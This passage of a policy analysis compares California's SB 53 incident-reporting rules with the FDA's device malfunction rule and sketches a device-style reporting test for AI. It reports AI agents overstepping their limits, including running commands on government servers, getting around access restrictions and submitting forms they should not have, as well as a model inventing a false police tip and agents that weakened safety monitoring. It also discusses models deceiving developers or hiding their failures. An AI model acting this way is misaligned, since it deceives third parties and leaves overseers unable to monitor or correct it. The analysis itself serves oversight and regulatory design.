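3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder,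 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The loss-of-control provision is broader than the device rule in one respect, because it counts any bodily injury, even a minor one. The provision on stolen weights is harder to use. If a thief copied a model in March and used it to hurt someone in November, the developer would have nothing to report in between and might never learn that the two events were connected.

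An earlier draft covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The draft also covered loss of control that damaged only property, and deception with no condition about catastrophic risk. Legislators later narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and stolen weights no longer counted unless harm resulted. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes, which included limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm."

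The law's whistleblower section keeps a little of the broader wording. Under that section, a theft of model weights that causes only property damage still counts as a critical safety incident. But this definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't create a duty to report.

### The deception clause and the malfunction test

| Element | Malfunction under the device rule | Deception clause in SB 53 |
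|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Any failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this |
| Severity | Likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury | Materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Recurrence | The company must presume it | No presumption |
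| Who decides | The manufacturer, which must keep a record of its reasoning | The developer, with no specific duty to record why it did not report |
| Normal deadline | 30 days | 15 days |
| Urgent deadline | Five work days, if the public needs protection from substantial harm | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Publicity | Most of the report appears in MAUDE | Confidential, with anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
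| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

A device malfunctions whenever it doesn't work as intended, but the deception clause covers only one way for a model to go wrong. It doesn't apply to a model that openly ignores an order to stop, or to one that deceives a customer but not its developer. The developer also has to decide what the deception was for. If an AI agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, the developer may not be able to tell from a log whether the agent was concealing its activity from monitoring or had made a mistake.

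The exception for tests is sensible because developers try to provoke deception to study it, and a duty to report every success would discourage them from trying. The exception is also fairly narrow. It should not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

The two rules differ most in their severity conditions. A ventilator company has to consider what would happen to the next patient if the machine stopped again. An AI developer has to decide whether one deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 provides neither a baseline for measuring the increase nor a figure for "materially." The FDA has never put a number on "remote" either, but it's much easier for an engineer to picture the next ventilator failure than to estimate how far a single lie has changed the chance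 of an unprecedented disaster.

Without a presumption of recurrence, the developer can also dismiss the deception as a fluke. Suppose a model performs 50 million tasks a month and hides part of its work from its developer's monitor in one task per million, or about 50 times a month. If the developer catches one case, it could argue that something so rare does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Under the FDA's presumption, it would have to assume that the model will do this again and consider what could happen while nobody is watching.

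The presumption wouldn't be enough by itself. If 1 hidden task in 100,000 led to a catastrophe, the developer could call the danger from the next one remote, and at 50 hidden tasks a month it would expect a catastrophe about once in 167 years. If 1 hidden task in 20 seriously injured one person, the device test would require a report after the first, even if it had hurt nobody. SB 53 might not require one, because an injury to one person is far below its catastrophic threshold. So a legislature that wanted earlier warnings would probably need to add the presumption and lower the severity threshold.

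### Who checks the developer's decision

Under both laws, the company initially decides whether to report. But the FDA can inspect a device maker's file on a malfunction the company decided not to report. SB 53 requires a developer to explain why an incident qualifies, but not to record why another one didn't, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect a developer's files. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so the Attorney General could sue one for ignoring its own procedure.

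California relies more on insiders and the public. Anyone can report a critical safety incident, although the office has to review only reports from developers. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on the risk of such incidents and have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the reporting rules. This protection could matter a great deal, since employees' letters exposed the Ancure failures after an inspection had missed them. But it doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

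The 15-day reporting period is half as long as the device rule's, but it may start later. A device maker's 30 days start once any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, while an AI developer's 15 days start when it discovers a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it has concluded that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which might take months. Device makers must also send the FDA important information they learn after filing, whereas SB 53 allows AI developers to amend their reports but doesn't require it.

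Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them. The law also has no equivalent of the federal government's powers to seize a misbranded device or prosecute its maker.

### Which harmless failures each law would catch

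The table applies the malfunction test and both versions of SB 53 to four invented events, none of which hurts anyone or damages anything.

| Event | Malfunction test | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Probably not, unless its specifications include security | Yes | No |
| A model controlling hospital equipment openly ignores an order to stop, and staff cut the power | Yes, if the risk of serious injury next time is not remote | No | No |
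| A model deceives its developer's monitor to keep operating a laboratory robot | Yes, if the risk of serious injury next time is not remote | Yes | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model deceives its developer's monitor while probing a bank's computers | No, if only money is at risk | Yes | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The malfunction test is narrower than SB 53 in one respect. It covers only failures that could cause death or serious injury, so it leaves out those that threaten only money, data or computer systems. SB 53 also counts property damage, though only above $1 billion. An AI reporting law that copied the device test word for word would miss many of the things an AI agent could do wrong with a company's network or bank account.

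California may also get some information about harmless failures from developers' risk summaries. Large developers must send these to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Their frameworks must address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. But a developer can summarize that risk without describing any particular event, so these summaries can't replace incident reports.

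### New York and the European Union

New York adopted California's definition, including its deception clause, in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that addresses incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

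The EU AI Act relies on realized harm. Its "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline is two days for the infrastructure category, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. A single death qualifies, so the European definition covers many events far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. But a company doesn't have to report a malfunction that someone caught before it did any of this damage, however bad the damage could have been.

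### No public reports, and pressure to change the definition

California does not appear to have disclosed any critical safety incident reports as of December 2026, though it may have received some. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing annual summaries for the Legislature and the governor until January 1, 2027. If only two or three developers have reported incidents, the office may struggle to write a useful summary without revealing who they are.

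The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that attackers could still exploit, but it becomes weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, and the exemption has no end date. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) warned that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform in use. Confidential reports would inform the state, but not the researchers and competing developers who might recognize the same fault elsewhere.

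The definition drew scrutiny after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the attack did not fit three of the law's four kinds of incident and that it was unclear whether it fit the fourth, which involves deception.

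OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had also written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

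Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but this review does not cover the law's definition of an incident. Written comments for the first review closed on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. In September, Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the department recommendations on implementing the law in a report published by Stanford HAI. The department can only advise the Legislature, which would have to change the incident definition itself. The July 2025 draft offers one alternative definition, which covered stolen weights and a wider range of deception.

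### The case for a narrow duty

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their June 2025 report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Drawing on reporting systems in health, transportation and cybersecurity, the report recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It advised officials to start with a tightly defined set of harms and revise the criteria as they learned from the reports.

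*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems, including several at the FDA, and makes a similar proposal. It would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, and leave less serious ones to voluntary reporting. The paper argues that overly broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with minor reports and make real threats harder to find.

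The FDA's old backlog of malfunction reports supports this concern, and an emergency services office that is new to AI could fall behind sooner. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitoring of AI systems also produces many alerts that people have to check. A duty to report every suspicious alert would create the most work for the developers that monitor their models most closely, and might tempt them to monitor less.

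The voluntary part of the proposal is less convincing. Gailmard and colleagues cite medical device reporting as a successful mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. But hospitals have always been free to report harmless malfunctions to the FDA, and they report very little. AI users may do somewhat better. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents.

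To encourage candor, Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. Similarly, people who report aviation safety problems to a NASA program get some immunity from enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but offers no such protection. It also lacks the device rule's assurance that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

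Gailmard and colleagues also warn that a regulator can learn little about the size of a risk from incident reports unless it knows how much people use the system. MAUDE has the same problem, but AI developers could supply usage figures more easily than device makers could. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count the tasks the model performs, while a pump maker may not know how often hospitals use its pumps.

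A reporting duty can be narrow without being limited to events that cause harm. Gailmard and colleagues would first cover events such as security breaches, safety-critical failures and malicious behavior that emerges in a model, all of which can happen without hurting anyone. One of the systems they list requires pilots and air traffic controllers to report near collisions in midair, a narrow category made up entirely of near misses. California could likewise have kept the theft of model weights as a reportable event without requiring developers to report every odd thing a model does.

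Starting narrow also makes more sense if an agency can widen the duty later. Gailmard and colleagues want legislators to let agencies update the list of reportable events. SB 53 gives no agency that power, so California has started narrow without an easy way to expand the duty.

### The case for a wider one

The strongest reason for a wider reporting duty is that catastrophes are too harmful to learn about by waiting for several to happen. The FDA could study infusion pumps using thousands of injury reports. If a regulator hears about an AI model only after it has killed more than 50 people, the first report comes too late to be much of a warning. LawAI makes a similar complaint, calling the catastrophic-harm provision an "exceptionally high bar" for a reporting requirement that imposes little burden.

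The volume of reports may also be less of a problem for California than it was for the FDA, because thousands of manufacturers report to the FDA and far fewer companies train frontier models. But each company could still produce a great many reports if the criteria were loose, so a wider reporting duty would need to be defined carefully.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a much broader scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would tell governments about actual harms, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, including deception, hacking and power-seeking. Independent experts would also receive information about risks, as would other developers that contributed their own reports. This would give companies something in return for reporting, which SB 53 does not. The scheme would also require government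 staff who could understand the reports and keep them secure, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that building this capacity would take significant time and talent.

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses. AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A wider law would also have to answer questions they raise, such as what counts as a near miss and whether repeated failures of the same model are one incident or many. The device rule treated every repetition as a separate event, and since the 1990s the FDA has been looking for ways to condense the resulting reports.

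## Applying the device test to AI misbehavior

In June and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on government websites in ways the companies had not intended. As far as anyone knows, this hurt nobody. Most of SB 53 does not cover events like these, but a test modeled on the device rule might. Whoever writes such a test has to decide what counts as a malfunction in a general-purpose model and how to judge what harm a repeat could cause.

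### An illustrative test

A device-style rule for AI could read as follows. The wording is only an illustration and does not come from any bill.

A developer must report an event if it has information that reasonably suggests that:

1. one of its AI systems, whether on sale or still in testing, acted against the developer's published account of intended behavior, the instructions for the task, or the limits on its access; and
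2. if that system or a similar one did the same kind of thing again, with the access such systems commonly have, the chance of serious harm would not be remote.

The developer must assume that the system will repeat the misbehavior. Serious harm means death or serious injury, disruption of an essential service, exposure of many people's private information, or major financial loss. An AI system that weakens its developer's monitoring always meets the second condition. The developer must tell any affected outside organization within five working days and the regulator within 30 days. If the developer decides not to report, it must keep a written record of its reasons.

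The presumption of recurrence, the phrase "not remote", the written record and the idea of a similar system all come from the device rule. A similar system here means an earlier or later version of the same model, or another product built on that model. The list of harms is wider than the device rule's because an agent with access to a bank account can do a great deal of damage without injuring anyone. The duty to tell outsiders is new. A hospital with a faulty pump knows that it owns the pump, but an organization whose website an agent has misused may not know that the agent exists.

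Some AI incident databases already include events that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events and that another database, AIAAIC, includes events that could have caused harm. But these databases depend heavily on news stories and public submissions, so they can't list a failure that only the developer knows about.

### A false tip to the police

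Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web access. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

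One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a page about a real unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

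Whether the model malfunctioned depends on what counts as its specification. Anthropic had forbidden it to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, type in personal data or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. If those instructions were the whole specification, Anthropic could argue that the model had followed them and that the person who wrote them had made the mistake. The device rule would support that argument, because it exempts harmless events caused solely by user error.

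Copying that exemption would be a mistake. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of these failures, but that people give models vague tasks every day. A model that invents a witness statement because nobody thought to forbid it is not working as intended. Anthropic seems to agree, since it lists the tip among forms that Claude should not have submitted. The failure therefore meets the first condition of the illustrative test.

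The second condition is harder to apply because "the same kind of thing" can be narrow or broad.

| Description of the failure | What a repeat might look like | Is serious harm more than a remote possibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a vague tip about an old case | Another tip that names nobody | Probably not |
| Gives invented information to a public authority | A false accusation against a real person, or a false emergency call | Quite possibly |
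| Submits a form it should have left alone | A false tip, an unwanted order or a payment | It depends on the form |

Engineers can usually describe a pump's fault in physical terms, such as a key that registers one press as two, but an AI model's developer chooses how to describe the model's fault. A developer that would rather not report will choose the description in the first row.

There were other forms besides the police tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic test model had submitted one visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. A reasonable rule would be to use the narrowest description that fits all the similar events the developer knows about. Here that would be something like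 "submits official forms without authorization," which rules out the first row.

Even so, this is a close call. Police treat anonymous tips with caution, and most false ones would probably waste an hour or two of a detective's time. A false tip that named someone could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, but the illustrative test doesn't list loss of liberty as a serious harm. A legislature that wanted to cover such cases would have to add it. Under the test as written, Anthropic could defend not reporting the tip if it recorded its reasons.

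### A government statistics portal

The Australian case is easier. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June, during internal training and evaluation. One model was researching the cost of public healthcare when, without logging in, it sent commands through the public interface of a Medicare statistics portal and got the server to execute them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that a model reached four Australian government systems in all.

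OpenAI says its model accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), both sides say there is no evidence that it accessed anyone's personal records. The portal's purpose is to give the public statistics, so the data was not especially sensitive.

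But the test concerns what could happen if the behavior recurred. The model ran commands on somebody else's server to complete an ordinary research task. If it did the same to a hospital's server, it could expose patient records or interrupt a service doctors were using. Poorly secured servers are common, so that risk is not remote. OpenAI would therefore have to report the event, even though the model found little of value.

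In October, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Under the illustrative test, the developer must report such an event without having to estimate the harm. An infusion pump with a broken alarm may still deliver the right dose, but nobody will hear a warning if it stops. Similarly, an agent that weakens monitoring may do nothing else wrong, but its developer is less likely to notice if it does.

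### When the authorities found out

The police called the delay in telling them about the false tip "unacceptable," and the Australian government waited even longer. In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

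| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 18 | June 18 |
| Developer found it | September 28 | Mid-August |
| Developer told the organization affected | October 7 | September 10 |
| Time from event to discovery | 72 days | About 8 weeks |
| Time from discovery to notice | 9 days | About 4 weeks |
| Total | 81 days | 84 days |

The device rule's 30-day deadline would have made little difference. The 30 days start when an employee learns of the event, so Anthropic would have met the deadline easily and OpenAI probably would have too. The illustrative test allows five working days to tell the affected organization, and both companies would have missed that deadline, Anthropic by two working days.

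OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agency a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The device rule doesn't allow companies to wait like that, and its system of supplemental reports would be sensible to copy. With an earlier report, the agency could have started checking its server in August.

The illustrative test also needs a clause requiring developers to search their agents' logs at least once a month, because a shorter deadline would not have dealt with the weeks in which nobody had read them. AI developers can keep a record of everything their agents do, whereas a device manufacturer has nothing to search when a nurse replaces a faulty pump and tells no one. A search in early June might have found the first visa application, and a search in early August might have found the false tip. Either discovery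 might have led Anthropic to fix the problem before some of the August visa applications.

Someone also has to receive the report. OpenAI emailed its notice to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. An employee read it the next day, September 11. The agency told Australia's cybersecurity authorities on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. A regulator with a dedicated channel would presumably have responded faster, but a channel isn't enough by itself, since the FDA has one and still left malfunction reports unread.

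On October 9, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional." The statement doesn't define an incident, and Curi and colleagues point out that it leaves unclear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. A company could read "incident" as covering only break-ins, or every strange thing a model does. The FDA needed a statute, a regulation and a list of criteria to make "malfunction" usable, and companies still disagree about it.

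### Copies with the same weights

The presumption of recurrence makes at least as much sense for AI as for devices. A bad keypad may cause one pump to fail while the next works fine, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a tendency in one copy is present in all of them.

A developer could object that models are partly random. The same model may do a task properly 1,000 times and misbehave on the next attempt, and its developer may be unable to make it happen again. But a model in wide use gets a great many attempts. Suppose it misbehaves once in 10,000 test tasks. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, which is roughly the 95 percent confidence interval. If customers give the model a million similar tasks, the expected number of repeats is:

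- at the lowest rate, 1,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5;
- at the highest rate, 1,000,000 ÷ 1,800 = about 560.

Even at the lowest rate, the chance of at least one repeat is about 92 percent. A developer that calls the first case a fluke is therefore probably wrong, unless its customers' tasks are very different from those in the test.

AI developers can also fix a fault faster than device makers can. BD had to recall more than 260,000 pump modules and parts because of sticking keys, whereas an AI company can replace the model on its own servers in a day. The company can then test the new version and ask to stop reporting the old fault, much as a device maker can use valid data to show that the danger has become remote. This would take many tests, because even if the new version does 100,000 tasks without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as 30 in a million.

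### Internal models and released ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. One, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

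The device rule's treatment of ventilators sold only in Europe is a close parallel. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could have to report what an unreleased version did if the released version might do the same.

The FDA's definition of a similar device would need changes, though, because it excludes devices that differ in ways that affect safety. In the hacking tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so Anthropic could say the two versions aren't similar. But those safeguards might not work every time, and the underlying model is the same or nearly so. It would be better to treat the versions as similar and let the developer show, with test results, that the safeguards make the danger remote.

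Many companies build products on someone else's model, which also complicates reporting. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an AI incident may be scattered among the developer, cloud providers and the companies that use the model, so none of them sees everything. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem by treating a company that writes a device's specifications as a manufacturer, even if another company makes the device. If both companies distribute it, both have to report, unless the FDA agrees that one can report for both. An AI law could take the same approach when a bank builds a customer service agent on OpenAI's model. The bank would know what the agent did to its customers, and OpenAI would know whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

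### Who writes the specification?

To decide whether a model has malfunctioned, a regulator needs to know how the developer intended it to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of this, in Claude's constitution and the Model Spec. Inventing a witness statement plainly conflicts with the honesty that both documents call for.

These documents are much less precise than a battery life on a label. They often require the model to use judgment, and two careful readers could disagree about whether it did. Ordinary mistakes also complicate the test, because every model gives some wrong answers, just as a stroke-detection program misses some strokes. The second condition excludes most trivial cases, since a clumsy answer to a history question is unlikely to hurt anyone. Regular measurement would work better than individual reports for harmful errors that are expected at some rate.

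A more serious concern is that the developer writes the document and can change it. Device makers also write their own labels, but a pump whose label claims less may be harder to sell, and the FDA reviews many devices before they go on the market. An AI developer that promised less would simply have fewer failures to report. The law could address this by setting a minimum that developers can't waive. For example, the law could always treat it as a failure when a model enters another organization's system without permission or deceives its developer. The instructions and access limits in the illustrative test partly serve this purpose, but the developer controls those too.

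### Catastrophes without a base rate

A ventilator company can estimate how often a shutdown injures a patient because ventilators have shut down before. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so a developer that catches a model weakening its own monitoring can't look up how often that leads to disaster.

Part of the answer is to ask about smaller harms. The illustrative test has no threshold of 50 deaths, so a developer has to consider whether the next break-in could expose patient records, a question security engineers can discuss sensibly. Some of the FDA's five criteria, such as the failure of an essential function, don't require estimating a probability, and neither does treating any weakening of monitoring as reportable.

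This still leaves open how to judge a small chance of an enormous loss. A 1 in 20 chance of one death is, on average, 0.05 deaths. A 1 in 20,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has the same average, yet most people would call 1 in 20,000 remote. A law could lower the required probability as the possible harm grows, but no engineer can tell whether a particular lie by a model implies a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe or a 1 in 20 million chance. There is no adequate answer to this objection at present. A list of behaviors that must always be reported would avoid the problem, but legislators would have to guess in advance which behaviors matter.

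### The same act with different access

The Medicare agent reached aggregate statistics, but the same method on another server might have reached medical records. A ventilator can also be more dangerous in a home than in a hospital, but it always does much the same job, while a general-purpose model might write poems for one customer and operate a chemical plant for another.

The illustrative test tells the developer to assume the access that such systems "commonly have." Without "commonly," the developer would have to assume whatever access the most dangerous customer might grant, and nearly every failure would be reportable. If the developer could consider only the access the model had at the time, misbehavior by a model with no access to anything important would never be reportable, and the developer would learn nothing from near misses. This standard is workable for the Medicare case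 because many agents browse the web and can send instructions to servers.

Counting only common kinds of access works less well for rare but dangerous uses. If only three of a developer's customers let an agent control industrial equipment, that access isn't common, but a failure there could do the most harm. The developer could warn those customers directly, or the law could name a few kinds of access that always count, such as access to power grids and laboratories. It would also help if developers knew more about how customers use their models. A developer may have no idea when a customer runs the model on its own computers.

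### Failures that a model hides

When an AI agent is suspected of misbehaving, the developer's evidence may come partly from the agent itself. Unlike a pump, a capable agent might delete a log entry or give a false account of what it did.

People concealed problems in the Ancure case too, and the truth came out because employees wrote to the FDA. Outsiders can also help with AI. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, for unauthorized access and found three cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth case. Nothing suggests that the model had hidden it, but the episode makes it hard to trust any single search, even by a company that wants to find the problem.

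Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four cases and no others as serious. Using an AI model was reasonable because people could not have read that many transcripts, but a reviewer that shares the weaknesses of the model it is checking may overlook the same things. A review by another developer's model, or by people reading a sample, would be a useful check.

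Logs that agents can't alter would also help, as would reports from the organizations whose systems an agent enters. But no reporting rule will reveal conduct that a model successfully hides from everyone, including its developer. This is true even of a rule triggered by harm, because people may not realize that a model caused the harm. The absence of reports would therefore be weak evidence that a highly capable model was safe.

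### Misbehavior during testing

The device rule covers marketed devices. The false tip, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's four hacking cases all happened during training or testing, so a law that copied this limit would cover them only if they could be tied to a released product. The false tip could easily be tied to one, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. If a model never reached the market, its developer might have no duty to report.

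Exempting tests from reporting makes sense because developers run them to find failures, and a company that had to report each one might test less. For the same reason, SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it. But the Philadelphia police and the Australian government had not agreed to take part in a test. Whether the developer meant the task as an exercise matters little once an agent affects an outside organization.

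So the line should depend on whether the conduct stayed inside the developer's own systems. The illustrative test would need to make this clearer by exempting evaluations that were fully contained and designed to provoke the behavior. An evaluation would lose the exemption if the model got out of those systems, even by accident. This rule is adequate for events like those of 2026.

The device test doesn't fully settle how to treat dangerous behavior in a contained test. If a released model repeatedly tries to disable a simulated safety system, the public has an interest in knowing, even though the system wasn't real. Device makers have to consider what they learn from testing their products that are on the market. An AI developer runs too many tests to report each result individually, but it could send periodic summaries, and the regulator could ask for details.

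### What the device record supports

Some of these choices rest on experience with devices, although much of that experience comes from cases in which the rule failed.

| Drafting choice | Basis in the device record |
|---|---|
| Keep written reasons for not reporting | Inspectors could see the flaws in Philips's 2018 hazard evaluation because the company had written it down |
| Presume recurrence | Ancure's delivery system kept jamming, and BD received 976 complaints about its pump keys |
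| Report before the investigation ends | Device makers file what they know and add the rest later |
| Search the records regularly | Philips reviewed foam complaints one at a time and missed the pattern |
| Leave out the user-error exemption | The FDA says user errors often reflect poor design, but it has kept the exemption |
| Treat internal and released versions as similar | The rule on foreign devices is a partial precedent |
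| Count harm to privacy, money and services | None |
| Always report weakened monitoring | None, apart from the loose comparison with pump alarms |
| Tell affected outsiders within five working days | None |

The requirement to keep a written record of the developer's reasons has the best support. Anthropic's decision about the false tip could reasonably go either way, and so could many others. A regulator can't remove that uncertainty by redrafting the test, but it can read a developer's reasons and tell other developers whether they were good enough. Over time, those rulings would define "not remote" for AI more clearly than any legislature could today. This works only if somebody has the power to inspect the records and uses it earlier than the FDA did with Philips.

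The presumption of recurrence also has good support, and the argument from shared weights strengthens it for AI. The choices at the bottom of the table are conjecture. They may be sensible, but nobody has tried them under a rule like this one. The five-working-day deadline in particular is a guess about how fast a company can find out which organization its agent affected.

The number of reports such a rule would produce is also a guess. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four cases of unauthorized access at that level of severity, which suggests that a rule limited to such cases would not overwhelm a regulator. But Anthropic has since disclosed milder cases, and OpenAI has its own. If developers had to report every form that an agent submitted by mistake, they would need a way to group similar events, and the regulator would need enough staff to read the reports.
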